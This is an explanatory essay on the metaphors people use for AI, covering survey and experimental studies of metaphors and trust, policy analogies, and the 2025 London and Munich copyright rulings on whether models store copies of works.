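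*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the public's own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked about 1,000 Americans a month for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain (about 10 percent each), followed by a search engine (9 percent). About 5 percent compared AI to a library or encyclopedia, 4 percent to a genie or fortune teller, 4 percent to a mirror, 1 percent to a god and 0.5 percent to a thief. Over the period, people became more likely to call AI a teacher, a friend or an assistant and less likely to call it a computer or a search engine.

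Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. The warmth scores look unreliable for individual answers, because "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" both scored as warm.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding people's metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21 percent.

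This is a correlation, and trust could easily influence the choice of metaphor rather than the other way around. An illustrator who already distrusts AI because she thinks AI companies took her drawings may call it a thief. A good or bad experience with a chatbot could also affect both a person's trust and their choice of metaphor. To find out whether metaphors change trust, researchers have to assign them at random, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did.

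In 2020, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested how metaphors affect users, using a chatbot that human operators secretly controlled. They described it to 260 people with different metaphors, some suggesting low competence, such as a toddler, and others suggesting high competence. The operators didn't know which metaphor a user had seen. People who expected less rated the chatbot more highly afterwards and were more willing to keep using it. In a separate study, metaphors of high competence made people more eager to try a system. So calling a chatbot an oracle might attract users and then disappoint them.

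*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) tested human-like language more generally. It randomly gave 954 people descriptions of fictional products in either human-like or more technical wording, and found no overall difference in which products they trusted. The kind of product seemed to affect trust more than the wording did.

Both experiments measured what people said about their trust or intentions. To test reliance directly, researchers could describe the same chatbot as an oracle to half its users and as a parrot to the other half, plant some errors in its answers, and count how many of the errors each group accepted. The crime experiments suggest the difference might be a few percentage points. It could be larger for people who have never used a chatbot.

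### Research programs and policies

Experts don't agree on a metaphor either. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Science* essay *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024) opens with the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski's comparison of the arrival of language models to the sudden appearance of a space alien. RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024) quotes a passage in which the variety of metaphors is a sign of how sharply people in AI disagree about these systems, whose successes and errors nobody understands well.

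A commentary published by NEPC, an education policy center at the University of Colorado, draws on Mitchell's essay to recommend metaphors that present AI as computation simulating particular tasks. That wording isn't neutral, because it assumes that a model doesn't actually perform the task, which we wouldn't assume of a calculator doing addition.

Metaphors can affect what researchers test. A researcher who thinks of a model as a mind may give it an exam written for people and compare its score with theirs, while one who thinks of it as a compressed file will first search the training data for the exam questions. Both tests are useful, but a researcher who only gives the exam may mistake recall for reasoning.

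The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, gives a historical example. In the early 1950s, Soviet campaigners attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected its comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to regard computers as tools to think with, and many worked on managing large systems instead of building thinking machines. The Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognize the label "artificial intelligence" until 1987. By then the US military's research agency was four years into a $1 billion program to build machines that think. But the campaign was part of a wider anti-American one that also targeted genetics and linguistics, so it is hard to say how much the metaphor contributed to the outcome.

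Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, including the stochastic parrot, the blurry JPEG, the brain, the weapon and the market, and describes how they can influence policy. If lawmakers treat AI as a product, they will probably turn to product safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development and harms to people's rights that don't resemble product defects. Proposals for an international AI organization modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency draw attention to different problems than proposals modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. These examples show that analogies accompany policies, but they are weaker evidence that analogies cause them, since officials may choose an analogy that fits what they already want to do.

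Some metaphors for AI imply a factual claim that can be false, such as the claim that a particular book is in a model's weights. Maas thinks that, in a sense, an analogy can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, but that is more reasonable for "AI is a product" than for metaphors like these.

### When a phrase becomes a badge

Some people complain that calling a model a "stochastic parrot" now shows the speaker's side in a dispute more than it describes the model. This is plausible because the phrase is so well known. In December 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that he and his readers were stochastic parrots, and the American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Few people who use the phrase are likely to have read the paper it comes from, which made a specific claim about meaning.

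The same could happen to "digital mind" or "god-like AI". In Cheng and colleagues' survey, "thief" may already work this way, because it expresses a judgment of the companies as much as an idea of how AI works.

We can test whether a metaphor still describes anything by asking the people who use it what they predict. Suppose one person calls the next model a parrot and another calls it a mind. If both expect it to solve about 20 of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems, they disagree about definitions or loyalties, but not about what the model can do. If the first expects none and the second expects 50, the words still express different beliefs, and the result will be evidence against at least one of them.

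On the blog Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak objects to people treating a metaphor as evidence. He distrusts articles that claim AI will certainly have some effect because it is "just like" something else. He still uses metaphors to build intuition in teaching and research.

### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

A copyright case can depend on whether a model contains copies of works or only patterns learned from them. Maas describes an American lawsuit in which artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics of that claim compared the generator to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting but keeps no copy. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether particular models contained copies.

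The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's model for generating pictures from written descriptions. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued over the use of its pictures but dropped most of its copyright case before the judgment. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty gave up its claim about training because the claim lacked a link to the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

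That left the claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that Getty called the model an infringing copy because making its weights in the UK would have infringed copyright, and didn't argue that the model stored its photographs. The judge rejected the claim on 4 November. She accepted that software can count as an "article" under the relevant law, but in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025), she wrote that the weights store no copies and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

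In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* (Klos, 2025), both sides agreed the lyrics were in the training data, and the main question at the hearing was whether the models had memorized them. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole, which is close to the London judge's description.

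The Munich court disagreed on 11 November. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. The court compared the lyrics with these answers and found the texts too long and complex to match by coincidence. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction, in addition to the one in each answer. European law has an exception that lets people copy works to analyze them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court accepted that this covers copying texts to prepare training data, but not the training itself. GEMA lost one part of the case, over altered lyrics that the chatbot had attributed to the lyricists.

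The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court considered nine texts that a chatbot had recited, while the claimant in London didn't allege storage. What a model has memorized also varies from work to work, as with *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about 100 of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. So the London judge's description can be right about Getty's photographs and wrong about some other pictures. A large model can contain both copies and patterns, so asking which of the two it is won't settle such cases.

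Courts could still differ on whether a model contains the works it can reproduce. The Munich court did not think it mattered that the lyrics exist in the models only as numbers that make certain words probable, because the models can output the lyrics. An English court with similar evidence would have to decide whether weights "store" a picture that someone can recover from them.

Whether a model contains a copy affects what companies have to do. If it does, blocking the output isn't enough, because the weights infringe. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. If a model contains only patterns, a company can train it in a country with permissive laws and bring it to the UK, where copyright owners can object only to its output. Appeals are pending in both the Munich and London cases,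 according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* and *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

Two American rulings from June 2025 suggest that a judge can reject another's analogy and still reach a similar result. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, compared authors' complaints about Anthropic's training to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Two days later Vince Chhabria, of the same court, rejected the comparison in a case against Meta, because no child can produce countless competing books. Yet each judge ruled that the training in his case was lawful. Chhabria did so because the authors had presented too little evidence that it harmed sales of their books, and he indicated that other authors might win. His rejection of the analogy could therefore matter more in a later case.

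### Doing without metaphors

One response to these problems is to describe models literally. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrot paper, also objects to the name of the whole field. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says "artificial intelligence" was a marketing label from its first use in a 1955 research proposal. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name that would cover several problems, appeal to funders and separate their work from cybernetics. "Probabilistic automation" is one proposed replacement.

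The reply is that metaphors are very hard to avoid. "Learning", "memory", "knowledge", "training" and "neural network" are all borrowed from descriptions of people and animals. Bender herself has called chatbots text-extruding machines, a metaphor from factories that squeeze plastic or pasta through a die.

A model can be described without metaphor, for example as "a function that gives a probability for each possible next token". This is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a model that has memorized a novel from one that hasn't, or a model that gives good medical advice from one that gives dangerous advice. A user who knows only this can't tell which answers to check. The experiment with 954 people also gives little reason to expect technical wording alone to make users more careful.

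Scientists usually define the words they borrow. Under the physics definition of "work", someone who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does none, and students get used to this. Researchers have also defined "memorized", as in the tests of models on whole books. Mistakes arise when someone starts with a word's technical meaning and ends with its everyday one, for example by arguing that the law should treat a model like a schoolchild because it "learns" from books.

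In the Munich case, the everyday meaning of "memorize" would have helped OpenAI, because people are free to memorize a song and nobody thinks their brains contain illegal copies. The court instead used a definition, quoted in CEPIC's *Groundbreaking Ruling* (2025), under which a model has memorized a text if it has taken in the complete text as well as extracting information from it. With this definition, the court could compare the nine lyrics with ChatGPT's output.
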